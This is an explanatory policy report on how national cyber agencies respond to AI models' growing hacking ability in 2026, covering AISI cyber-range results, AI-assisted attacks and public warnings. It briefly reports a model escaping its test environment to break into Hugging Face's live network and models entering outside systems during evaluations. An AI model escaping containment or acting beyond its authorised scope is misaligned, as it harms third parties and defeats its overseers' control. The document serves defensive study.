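# How National Cyber Agencies Can Respond to Sudden Advances in AI Hacking

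## What national cyber agencies do and what faster AI hacking changes

A national cyber agency is the state body responsible for a country's civilian cyber defence, such as the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) or the United States' Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These agencies mostly defend systems they do not own, including those of hospitals, water companies, town councils and small firms, so much of their job is getting the owners to make those systems harder to break into. They publish advice, warn of attacks, help victims recover and, in some countries, order fixes or run their own protective services.

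National cyber agencies' work centers on software vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a program or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using one. Writing a sophisticated exploit used to take skilled people days or weeks, which gave agencies some time to warn system owners and owners some time to act. In 2026 AI models began to do much of this work in hours, at a price that would not deter an ordinary criminal. Attackers' goals have changed little. AI mainly adds speed, scale and efficiency, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

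### Agencies, CERTs and regulators

A CERT (computer emergency response team), which many laws call a CSIRT, receives reports of computer security incidents, warns those affected and helps them respond. A national CERT serves a whole country. Under NIS2, the European Union's main cyber security directive, every member state must have at least one. These teams must issue early warnings, if possible in near real time, help organisations in critical sectors deal with incidents, and scan those organisations' systems for serious flaws on request. They may also scan the organisations' internet-accessible systems without being asked, as long as the scan is not intrusive and does not disrupt services.

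A regulator can set binding security duties and penalise companies that breach them. NIS2 regulators can inspect premises, demand audits and evidence, and issue binding instructions with a time limit. If a company in the most critical group misses a final deadline, the regulator can suspend its authorisation to provide a service, or seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managing it. Member states must also set the maximum fine for these companies at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, divides the roles the same way in *Supervision of entities in scope*, with CERTs giving organisations operational help and regulators making sure they comply with the law.

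A member state may still house its CERT inside its regulator, but the UK keeps the two separate. The government formed the NCSC in 2016 from several existing units, including the national CERT, and made it part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and some digital services, describes the NCSC as the country's technical authority, which monitors incidents, issues warnings and gives technical support to the regulators, who handle enforcement. In a 2023 guide for victims, the NCSC stressed that it "isn't a regulator" and promised not to share their details with one without first asking them. The promise is useful because a company that fears a fine for being hacked has a reason to keep quiet, and the NCSC needs its report to warn others. However, without a regulator's powers, the NCSC cannot make a private company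 install anything.

CISA can give orders, but its authorities "only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," according to a CISA official quoted by AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics. On 10 June 2026, it issued a binding directive that requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and lets them put off lesser ones (CISA, 2026). CISA strongly encouraged state governments and private operators of power grids or pipelines to do the same.

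Agencies have other powers that are less like policing. They issue certifications or set the standards that other certifiers use. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, for example, is a baseline certification, which shows that an organisation meets a short list of basic controls. Agencies coordinate with counterparts abroad, and between people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. They also run services, such as the NCSC's Early Warning service, which already sends organisations automated alerts. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the NCSC plans to spend £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

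### The life of a flaw

How much an agency can achieve with any of these powers depends on the stage a flaw has reached when the agency uses it. One recent case went through these stages in an orderly way. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search widely used software for flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported the flaw to OpenBSD's maintainers and described it publicly only after they had patched it.

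This is coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to the product's maker and publishing it once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. For flaws that still lacked a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing the details now. A CERT can step in when the finder and the maker cannot reach each other or agree on dates. NIS2 requires each EU state to name one CERT to contact the companies concerned, negotiate the timetable and keep the finder anonymous on request.

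An attacker can strike at several points along the way.

Before discovery by a defender, the flaw is open to anyone who finds it alone. For 27 years that was OpenBSD's position. If attackers are already using a flaw when its existence becomes public, it is a zero-day. (Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about.)

After someone privately reports a flaw, only a few people are meant to know about it until the software maker releases a patch. That secrecy fails if someone else finds the same flaw, which becomes more likely when many people can run a capable model over the same code.

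Publishing a patch and a description of the flaw shows defenders what to fix and attackers where to look. Attackers then search for systems whose owners have not yet acted. The installed fix, meaning the patch running on the user's machine, protects the system, but it may come long after the vendor fix. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can reach a system through a known flaw. It closes when the owner installs the fix or takes the system offline. Old systems whose makers have stopped issuing patches stay exposed until someone takes them offline.

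Attackers have become faster at exploiting published flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a 2026 policy brief from the think tank IAPS, reports that the average time from publication to exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. The data come from a tracking website that matched 3,529 flaws with exploits. IAPS describes the end point once as a working exploit and once as confirmed exploitation, which are different events. The sample also leaves out flaws that nobody ever exploited. And if the website groups flaws by year of publication, the 2026 average cannot yet include flaws that attackers will first use in later years, so the latest figure would be too low. That probably does not explain all of a drop from years to hours, but the 20-hour figure is best read as how quickly attackers get to the flaws they want most.

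Owners are much slower. For a 2024 report that IAPS cites, the security company TXOne Networks surveyed 150 organisations that run industrial systems, the kind that control power plants and production lines. Only 15% installed patches at least monthly. Lack of staff or expertise was among the main obstacles for 48%, and worry about downtime for 47%. According to Martin, the NCSC's annual review of November 2026 found that even state-sponsored hackers often got in because victims had been too slow to install available patches.

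### A simple model of exposure

A small formula helps to keep apart the things an agency might try to change. It is a deliberate simplification:

expected compromises = exposed systems × days each stays exploitable × daily chance of a successful attack

"Expected" has its statistical sense here, the average one would see if the same situation played out many times. The numbers below are invented.

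| Situation | Exposed systems | Days exploitable | Daily chance per system | Expected compromises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI advance | 1,000 | 40 | 0.0005 | 20 |
| AI raises the daily chance fourfold | 1,000 | 40 | 0.002 | 80 |
| Owners cut the window to 10 days | 1,000 | 10 | 0.002 | 20 |
| Owners also halve the exposed systems | 500 | 10 | 0.002 | 10 |

Because the factors multiply, if one rises fourfold, the others must fall by a combined factor of four to keep the number of compromises the same. If AI had raised the daily chance of compromise tenfold, to 0.005, the first 1,000 systems would yield 200 compromises. To get back to 20, owners would have to patch within four days, which many could not do. They could also get back to 20 by taking half the systems off the internet and patching the rest within eight days, which may be easier for an organisation that has to test every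 update before installing it.

The formula slightly overcounts because it can count the same system as compromised twice. Counting each system at most once gives about 77 in the second row instead of 80, a difference that does not matter at these odds. It matters more that the formula treats all systems as interchangeable. Attackers choose their targets, and a firewall that guards a whole company is worth more to them than a forgotten web page.

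The daily chance also changes over time, staying close to zero until someone has an exploit and then jumping. In the IAPS figures, the exploit arrives an average of 23 days after publication in 2025 and 20 hours after in 2026. An owner who installs a fix 40 days after publication is therefore in danger for 17 days on the 2025 average and 39 days on the 2026 average. An owner who needs only ten days would have finished well before the exploit existed on the 2025 average, but is in danger for nine of the ten days on the 2026 average. Faster exploit-writing can therefore more than double the risk for slow patchers, and it removes nearly all the safety that fairly quick patchers used to have. That helps to explain why the NCSC asked owners in December 2026 to patch internet-connected systems "within hours (rather than days)", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026),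 a news report on the advice.

### Which factor each kind of action changes

| Agency action | Factor it mainly aims at | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|---|
| Public advice and warnings | Exposed systems; days exploitable | Owners disconnect what need not be online and patch sooner |
| Vulnerability notification (a message to one owner about one exposed system) | Days exploitable | The owner learns of an opening that nobody in the organisation had noticed |
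| Orders with a deadline | Days exploitable | Delay becomes a breach of duty |
| Regulation and baseline certification | All three | Owners retire unsupported software, patch on schedule and require strong logins |
| Coordinated disclosure | Daily chance | Attackers do not learn the details while no fix exists |
| Differential access (a powerful model goes to trusted defenders first) | Exposed systems; daily chance | Defenders fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool |
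| Services the agency runs itself | Daily chance; days exploitable | The agency blocks attacks, or finds and closes openings |

Helping victims is not in the table because it changes none of the factors. Good incident response reduces the damage from each compromise, but the formula covers only the number of compromises.

Agencies' advice can be sorted the same way. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, calls for reducing the "attack surface", which means having fewer exposed systems. Of its other recommendations, faster patching shortens the window, tighter access controls lower the daily chance, and rehearsing for incidents limits the damage. The agencies noted that none of these actions is new.

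Whoever runs the system controls two of the three factors. This is roughly why the NCSC is optimistic. Martin reported that it believes the "structural advantage" will stay with defenders, because they own the environment and can monitor and change it. The argument holds for owners who act, but it is weaker for a hospital with two technicians and a scanner that runs on software nobody has updated in years. The agency cannot disconnect that scanner. In most countries it can write to the hospital, but the letter's effect depends on whether anyone there reads it and has time to respond.

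The models that help attackers also help software makers find flaws, and every fix gives owners another patch to install, a side effect the table does not show. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. If owners cannot keep up, finding and fixing flaws faster could lengthen the average window.

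### 2026 in outline

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave access to a group of technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in that software before attackers had a comparable model.

On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a joint statement saying that they expected frontier AI to transform both attack and defence, and that the timeline "is not years, it is months".

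On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A step change here means a jump in AI models' hacking ability large enough to make earlier risk assessments wrong, and the NCSC told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or before was now probably out of date. The NCSC was responding to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published the same day, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. The NCSC expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach a similar level during 2027.

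## How agencies learn that AI hacking ability has jumped

An agency can learn that AI models have become better at hacking by testing the models or by noticing that organisations report more attacks. Tests give earlier warning but take place on artificial networks. Attack reports come from real networks, but only after the damage, and they rarely show how much of the work a model did. In 2026 the UK, which unlike many states can test models itself, had both kinds of evidence.

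### The Last Ones

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI built a 32-step attack route into it. A human expert would need about 14 hours to complete the route, according to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a page of research notes on the tests.

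In early 2026 the best model on this range was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged about 16 steps, six times as many as the models of 18 months before, and each attempt cost about £65. In April AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model finished twice as often. The later version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

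Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. For a model that succeeds in 3 of 10, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 of 10 it runs from 26% to 88%. The true gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores, or close to zero. But ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish, which is most of what an agency needs to know for a warning, because at these prices a criminal can pay for several failed attempts.

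Steady progress can also look sudden when an attack has many steps. If a model has a 90% chance of getting through each of the 32 steps, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 96% per step it succeeds 27% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so this is only an illustration. Someone who tested only single skills would see a gain of nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, while the chance of a complete break-in rose more than twentyfold.

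*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the AI testing company Irregular, partly fits this pattern. GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol by fairly small margins on single tasks, scoring 100% against 94% in simulating network attacks and 100% against 85% in finding and exploiting flaws. But it also solved a longer scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. To notice a sudden jump early, an agency therefore needs tests of whole attacks, which are slower and more expensive to build.

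### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research parts. Its protections include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on the machines that detects and blocks attacks.

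*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how AISI tested whether a model could find a route through Zero Energy, a network that experts had already checked for weaknesses. AISI planted no route in it. AISI gave each model a machine with network access, no login credentials and one objective: to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal | Typical run |
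|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 steps (average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps (average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 (medians) |
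| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 (medians) |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor's and cost about 40% as much. News reports emphasized its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, but the medians are a better guide to what an attacker would pay. AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have done better with more time, a bigger budget or different prompts.

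AISI was as surprised by how the models got in as by their score. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

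AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and two models beat it the first time it was used, so the range is now less useful for measurement. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which puts its success rate on this network above about 74% but doesn't show how much harder a network it could have handled. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

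In November, OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cyber security, the top tier of its risk framework. A model gets this rating if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported the rating, particularly because the models had worked from a high-level goal alone.

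### What made the test easier or harder than a real attack

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so its test measured more than an ordinary customer can get from the models. In tests that used tricks to get around such safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI. Those figures count single requests, and an attack takes many, so they do not translate directly into the chance of completing an attack. Ability without safeguards is still the right thing for an agency to measure, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

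Automated protection ran on the network's machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI therefore did not learn whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage while defenders tried to stop them.

A configuration mistake in the range's router also gave the models a head start, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI compared this to beginning with a foothold inside the network. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside and from an existing foothold separately. The mistake probably matters less for comparing models than for judging how hard the network was to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and failed every time, so the head start alone was not enough.

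Two smaller conditions also made the network easier to attack. AISI had turned off a built-in Windows security feature that did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems' latest patches dated from before September. The network was therefore at least ten weeks behind on updates when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Many real owners let their networks fall that far behind, though a careful owner would not.

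It is less clear whether other conditions made the attack easier or harder. The network was small and entirely on the firm's own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage logins. It had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that companies tend to accumulate. An attacker would find fewer openings in such a network but would also have less to search through.

The models could have done better with internet access or human guidance, which AISI did not give them. AISI also thought that bigger budgets and better software around the models could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker.

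### The attacks of autumn 2026

The evidence from real networks came later and is much rougher. On 22 September, the journalist Alexander Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. This was his own summary, which he did not attribute to the NCSC, and he gave no count.

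Nine weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack largely by itself. Developers originally wrote these frameworks for authorised security testing. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

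The September and November statements can both be right. An organisation may take weeks to notice an intrusion and weeks more to report it, so a rise that began in September would hardly have been visible on the 22nd. But Martin's account of the NCSC announcement contains no numbers either, and a marked rise from a low level could still be small compared with the total.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, up from fewer than seven. Observers suspect that AI played a part in many of the breaches.

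An eightfold increase is unlikely to be noise, but the regulator counts reports, and one attack can produce many. If intruders break into a company that stores data for hundreds of others, each of those customers may have to file its own report. The regulator also counts only breaches of personal data, so its figures would miss an attack that stopped a factory without exposing any. The comparison is also between two parts of a single year, and only a longer series could show how unusual a month like October is.

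### What an incident report can attribute to AI

After a break-in, investigators can usually find out which weakness the attacker used, how fast the attacker moved and which tools left traces. They have to infer from those traces whether an AI model chose the steps. At present this is often easy, because AI hacking frameworks try every possible opening and repeat themselves faster than any human could.

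Investigators can wrongly attribute an attack to AI or fail to notice that AI was used. Criminals have run fast automated scans for decades without AI, and an investigator who expects AI may see it in an ordinary script. An attacker might also use a model to write an exploit on a private computer and then launch the attack by hand, leaving nothing in the victim's logs to distinguish it from human work. The NCSC warned that the frameworks may become less noisy if their makers begin to prioritise stealth. In that case, the number of attacks that investigators attribute to AI could fall while the real number rises.

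AI companies can sometimes see what victims cannot, because they keep records of how customers use their models. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists that case with two others from the summer of 2026. In July a model escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. The consultancy sells cyber security services and argues for more spending on them, yet its list is short. This fits Martin's observation that nothing like a wave had appeared by September.

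Agencies learn less from this source as attackers move to open-weight models, because a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware sends no records to its developer. Evidence can then turn up only on the victims' networks.

Even a perfect record of which attacks used AI would not show how many happened because of AI. The NCSC found that the autumn attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was otherwise out of reach. A criminal without AI could have broken into the same organisations. Whether one would have, and how many organisations one criminal could have attacked in a week, depends on cost and labour, which incident reports do not record. The NCSC also points to cost and labour. It says the frameworks are cheap to run, search exhaustively and adjust quickly after a failed attempt, and that a forgotten key that might once have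 gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

### Whether the results carry over to defended networks

The Zero Energy results may reveal little about how well a model would attack a network with active defenders. Irregular's evaluation gives this doubt some support. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks that involve evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its ability to hide had barely changed even though it had become much better at breaking in. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened too, but given the old patches, the disabled protection and the router mistake, it was probably less secure than the targets Irregular had in mind.

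Many security professionals were already tired of grander predictions. Johnson (2026) collected their objections in September in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, complained that people were using cyber security as an excuse for arguments about AI doom. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, argued that companies can monitor AI agents, limit their permissions and detect odd behaviour, with some loss of speed. Anthropic's chief executive had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC (not the reporter), called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the swarm would survive on the internet or escape law enforcement.

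The NCSC makes a much smaller claim. According to KBY Technologies, its December post cautioned that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can now reliably break into every well-defended organisation. The agency did think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or its more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It expected such attacks to be detectable. The agency and the sceptics therefore agree that established defences work, and they mostly disagree about how many organisations have those defences and have somebody watching for attacks.

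Detection helps only if a person acts on it in time. If an attacker started GPT-6.2 Astra against a network like Zero Energy at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it would finish before 9:30 on Saturday morning at the median speed. The slower GPT-6 Astra would finish at about 12:30 on Sunday. A bank with a 24-hour security team would have a good chance of interrupting either run. A firm whose two technicians come back on Monday wouldn't see the alerts until then, so a test with automated protection and no human defenders is quite realistic for that firm.

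Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders are not ready to let AI respond at night. In the September post that Martin reported, he argued that an attacking model gets a clear signal of whether its exploit worked, while a defending model often gets no such signal. A defending model also acts on live systems, where a faulty patch or firewall rule can cause an outage, so a human has to weigh each step. He concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up.

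Real intrusions also support the sceptical reading. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into outside systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The autumn attackers also succeeded mostly through familiar weaknesses. The sceptical reading holds up for well-defended organisations, but others were already vulnerable to attackers using weaker models than the ones AISI tested.

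### How much warning the tests give

AISI's tests put agencies ahead of attackers only until attackers have an equally capable model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that lead began in mid-November, when OpenAI released the model with safeguards and kept a more permissive version for approved security users. It ends when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

AISI's reporting puts open-weight models four to six months behind the frontier, according to KBY Technologies. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates a slightly longer lag for hacking skills. The NCSC named only a year, 2027. The table counts the lags from mid-November and the warning time from 1 December, when AISI published.

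| Estimate | Lag | Open models catch up | Warning from 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 4 to 6 months | Mid-March to mid-May 2027 | 3½ to 5½ months |
| Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | Mid-May to mid-June 2027 | 5½ to 6½ months |
| NCSC | "During 2027" | January to December 2027 | 1 to 13 months |

Agencies should probably plan on the shorter end. GPT-6 Astra beat the same range and came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, so the lag for that level of ability began earlier than the table assumes. Attackers who buy illegally resold access to commercial models don't have to wait for an open one, though they still have to get past the safeguards. The lag is also an average over past models, and a single strong release could shorten it.

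Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model of similar skill would arrive between early August and early November. The rise the NCSC saw began in September, and the agency named cheap, capable open models as one cause. The timing fits that lag but may be a coincidence, since the attackers were exploiting weaknesses that far less capable models could find.

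Once a model's weights are public, testing it gives a government no head start, because anyone can already download it. The British and American institutes still test such models. In July they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete working exploit (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Agencies can use such results to learn what attackers can already do and decide how urgent an alert should be.

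Longer forecasts, such as the projection to 2028 in NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), could in principle give agencies more time. But AISI has repeatedly had to revise its own forecasts of AI hacking ability upwards this year, and it sees no sign that progress is slowing. Harder ranges also take time to build. Zero Energy took five months, about as long as open models need to catch up. If AISI began a successor on the day of the result, attackers might already have a model that could beat Zero Energy by the time the successor was ready.

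## What public warnings and guidance achieve

Issuing a public warning is the quickest way for an agency to act on evidence like AISI's. It needs no legal power and can in principle reach every organisation in the country on the same day. But it makes systems safer only if people notice the warning, see that it applies to them, find the money or time to act, and then change their systems.

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, is a good guide to how many people in the UK get that far. The polling company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities for it between August and December 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview, so the results describe how organisations treated official advice before the alarms of 2026.

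### Where readers drop out

Warnings first lose precision inside the agency, when analysts put a judgement into words. The NCSC's formal assessments use a probability yardstick in which each phrase, such as "realistic possibility", stands for a fixed range of likelihoods. Its blog posts and joint statements are less precise. The most quoted line from the Five Eyes statement in June, "The timeline is not years, it is months", gives no likelihood and leaves unclear what will have happened within those months. The NCSC's December phrase "possible – perhaps likely" could mean a probability above or below 50%.

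Press headlines can misstate a warning and leave out its advice. The day after the June statement, CBS News ran a news agency report as *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, but the agencies had written that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) presented as a future threat something the agencies had described as already happening. An executive who read only these headlines would have learned that a threat was approaching, but not what to do about it. The security press kept more of the advice, but many of its readers already work in security. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, kept the request that boards oversee how their IT and security teams protect networks. In December Zorz put the NCSC's call to revisit risk assessments in the headline,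 while Constantin led with the five-hour break-in.

Few organisations go to the agency for guidance. When interviewers asked where they got information or guidance on cyber security, 1% of businesses named the NCSC and 4% named any public body, while 27% named an outside consultant or IT provider. Most respondents had to answer from memory, so these figures understate how many have seen official material. But the interviews also suggest that businesses turn elsewhere for advice. The chief executive of one small business said that the IT provider "has the final say", and the owner of a very small business had asked their grandchildren for help.

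Many small firms, then, need their IT supplier to read the warning. In December, KBY Technologies turned the NCSC's post into a list of tasks for the week. Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, turned the June statement into legal and business steps for companies. Since 48% of businesses and 64% of small ones have an external cyber security provider, an agency that persuaded these providers would reach many firms that never look at its website.

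Boards often show interest in cyber security without committing to it. Senior managers treat it as a high priority in 72% of businesses, according to DSIT and the Home Office, but only 31% of businesses have a board member responsible for it. Among medium-sized businesses, the share whose senior managers get an update at least once a year fell from 78% to 70%. Money is often the obstacle. One small health and social care business said it could not find £18,000 for new computers.

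When given a list of official campaigns and guides, 58% of businesses recalled at least one. Of those, 38% said they had changed something as a result (about 22% of all businesses), and 23% said they had made a technical change (about 13% of all businesses). These figures are probably too high, because the person answering was usually the one responsible for security and had a reason to remember doing something.

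The NCSC now asks organisations to apply security updates to internet-connected systems within hours, but only 34% of British businesses had a policy of applying them within 14 days.

None of this measures whether a particular warning makes anyone patch sooner. To find out, researchers would have to compare how fast owners fixed flaws that an agency had publicised with how fast they fixed similar flaws that it had not. They would also have to account for agencies publicising the worst flaws, which owners might have hurried to fix anyway. The 2026 statements from the Irish, New Zealand, Isle of Man and Five Eyes agencies included no plan for checking whether readers had acted.

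### What the agencies advised in 2026

The earliest of these statements were cautious. On 16 April, the Isle of Man's Cyber Security Centre wrote in its *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026) that there was "no immediate threat" and listed seven familiar controls, from patching to board-level engagement. Ireland's NCSC judged in its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model* that defenders had the advantage for now, because only selected defenders had the model. It told organisations to expect more patches and to review their inventories and unsupported components, and it asked AI developers to involve national CSIRTs before releasing dangerous capabilities.

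Both agencies relied on what Anthropic had published. AISI reported its own test of the model the same month, but neither agency mentioned that test. The two texts share some phrasing, including "patching discipline", so one may have drawn on the other.

New Zealand's NCSC followed on 23 April with *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), which has separate lists for senior leaders and technical staff. The leaders' list consists of questions for their security team, such as how its patching programme would cope with more frequent patching. The one fairly new item on the technical list is that developers should consider using frontier models to check their code for flaws before releasing an update.

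In May the British agency published *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, a blog post about the surge in software fixes it expected AI to cause. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, the post advised organisations to turn on automatic updates, including on embedded devices, and to rank patches by risk where they could not automate. It also told them to replace technology that no longer receives updates, particularly where outsiders can reach it. The June statement repeated much of this advice for executives and called unsupported systems "strategic liabilities".

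The December post therefore added little except a call to act faster. KBY Technologies noted that the NCSC itself said the advice was not new. The three priorities were to shrink the internet-facing edge (the systems anyone on the internet can reach), take legacy systems offline, and strengthen everything else. For the edge, the agency asked owners whether they knew what was exposed, maintained it fast enough, could spot suspicious activity, and could isolate and recover the affected systems. It advised owners who cannot scan, patch or monitor an exposed system to plan to replace or remove it, and to assume in the meantime that someone may already have broken in.

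| Advice | Who gave it in 2026 | Could a small firm do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on automatic updates | NCSC (May) | Yes, usually in the settings |
| Require a second login factor | New Zealand (April); NCSC (December, preferring passkeys) | Yes; 47% of businesses already do for some systems |
| Take systems off the internet | Isle of Man, New Zealand (April); Five Eyes (June); NCSC (December) | Often, with help from its IT provider |
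| Replace unsupported systems | NCSC (May, December) | Only if it can pay for new ones |
| Patch exposed systems within hours | NCSC (December) | Only where updates install themselves |
| Monitor continuously for intruders | NCSC (December); in milder form, Isle of Man, New Zealand (April) | Usually only through a supplier |
| Use AI for defence | New Zealand (April); Five Eyes (June) | Rarely by itself |

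The judgements in the last column are rough, but they suggest that the easiest items are also the oldest. The newest advice suits organisations with security staff. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, for instance, points to joint work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate the response. A dental practice has nobody to do that work, but it could turn on automatic updates in an afternoon. It would then matter much less how quickly an attacker can write an exploit.

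### Warning fatigue

Britain's NCSC issued at least five public warnings about AI or its consequences between May and 1 December, three of them within 28 days. Critics argue that people stop listening when they hear the same advice with rising urgency. Some evidence supports them. Among businesses that had seen government guidance, the share that did nothing about it rose from 39% to 46% in a year, and among charities from 35% to 51%. Some interviewees wanted the NCSC to continue its work without swamping them. A manager at a medium-sized business asked, "Is there a saturation point with government?" Others were unsure whether messages that appeared to come from the government were genuine.

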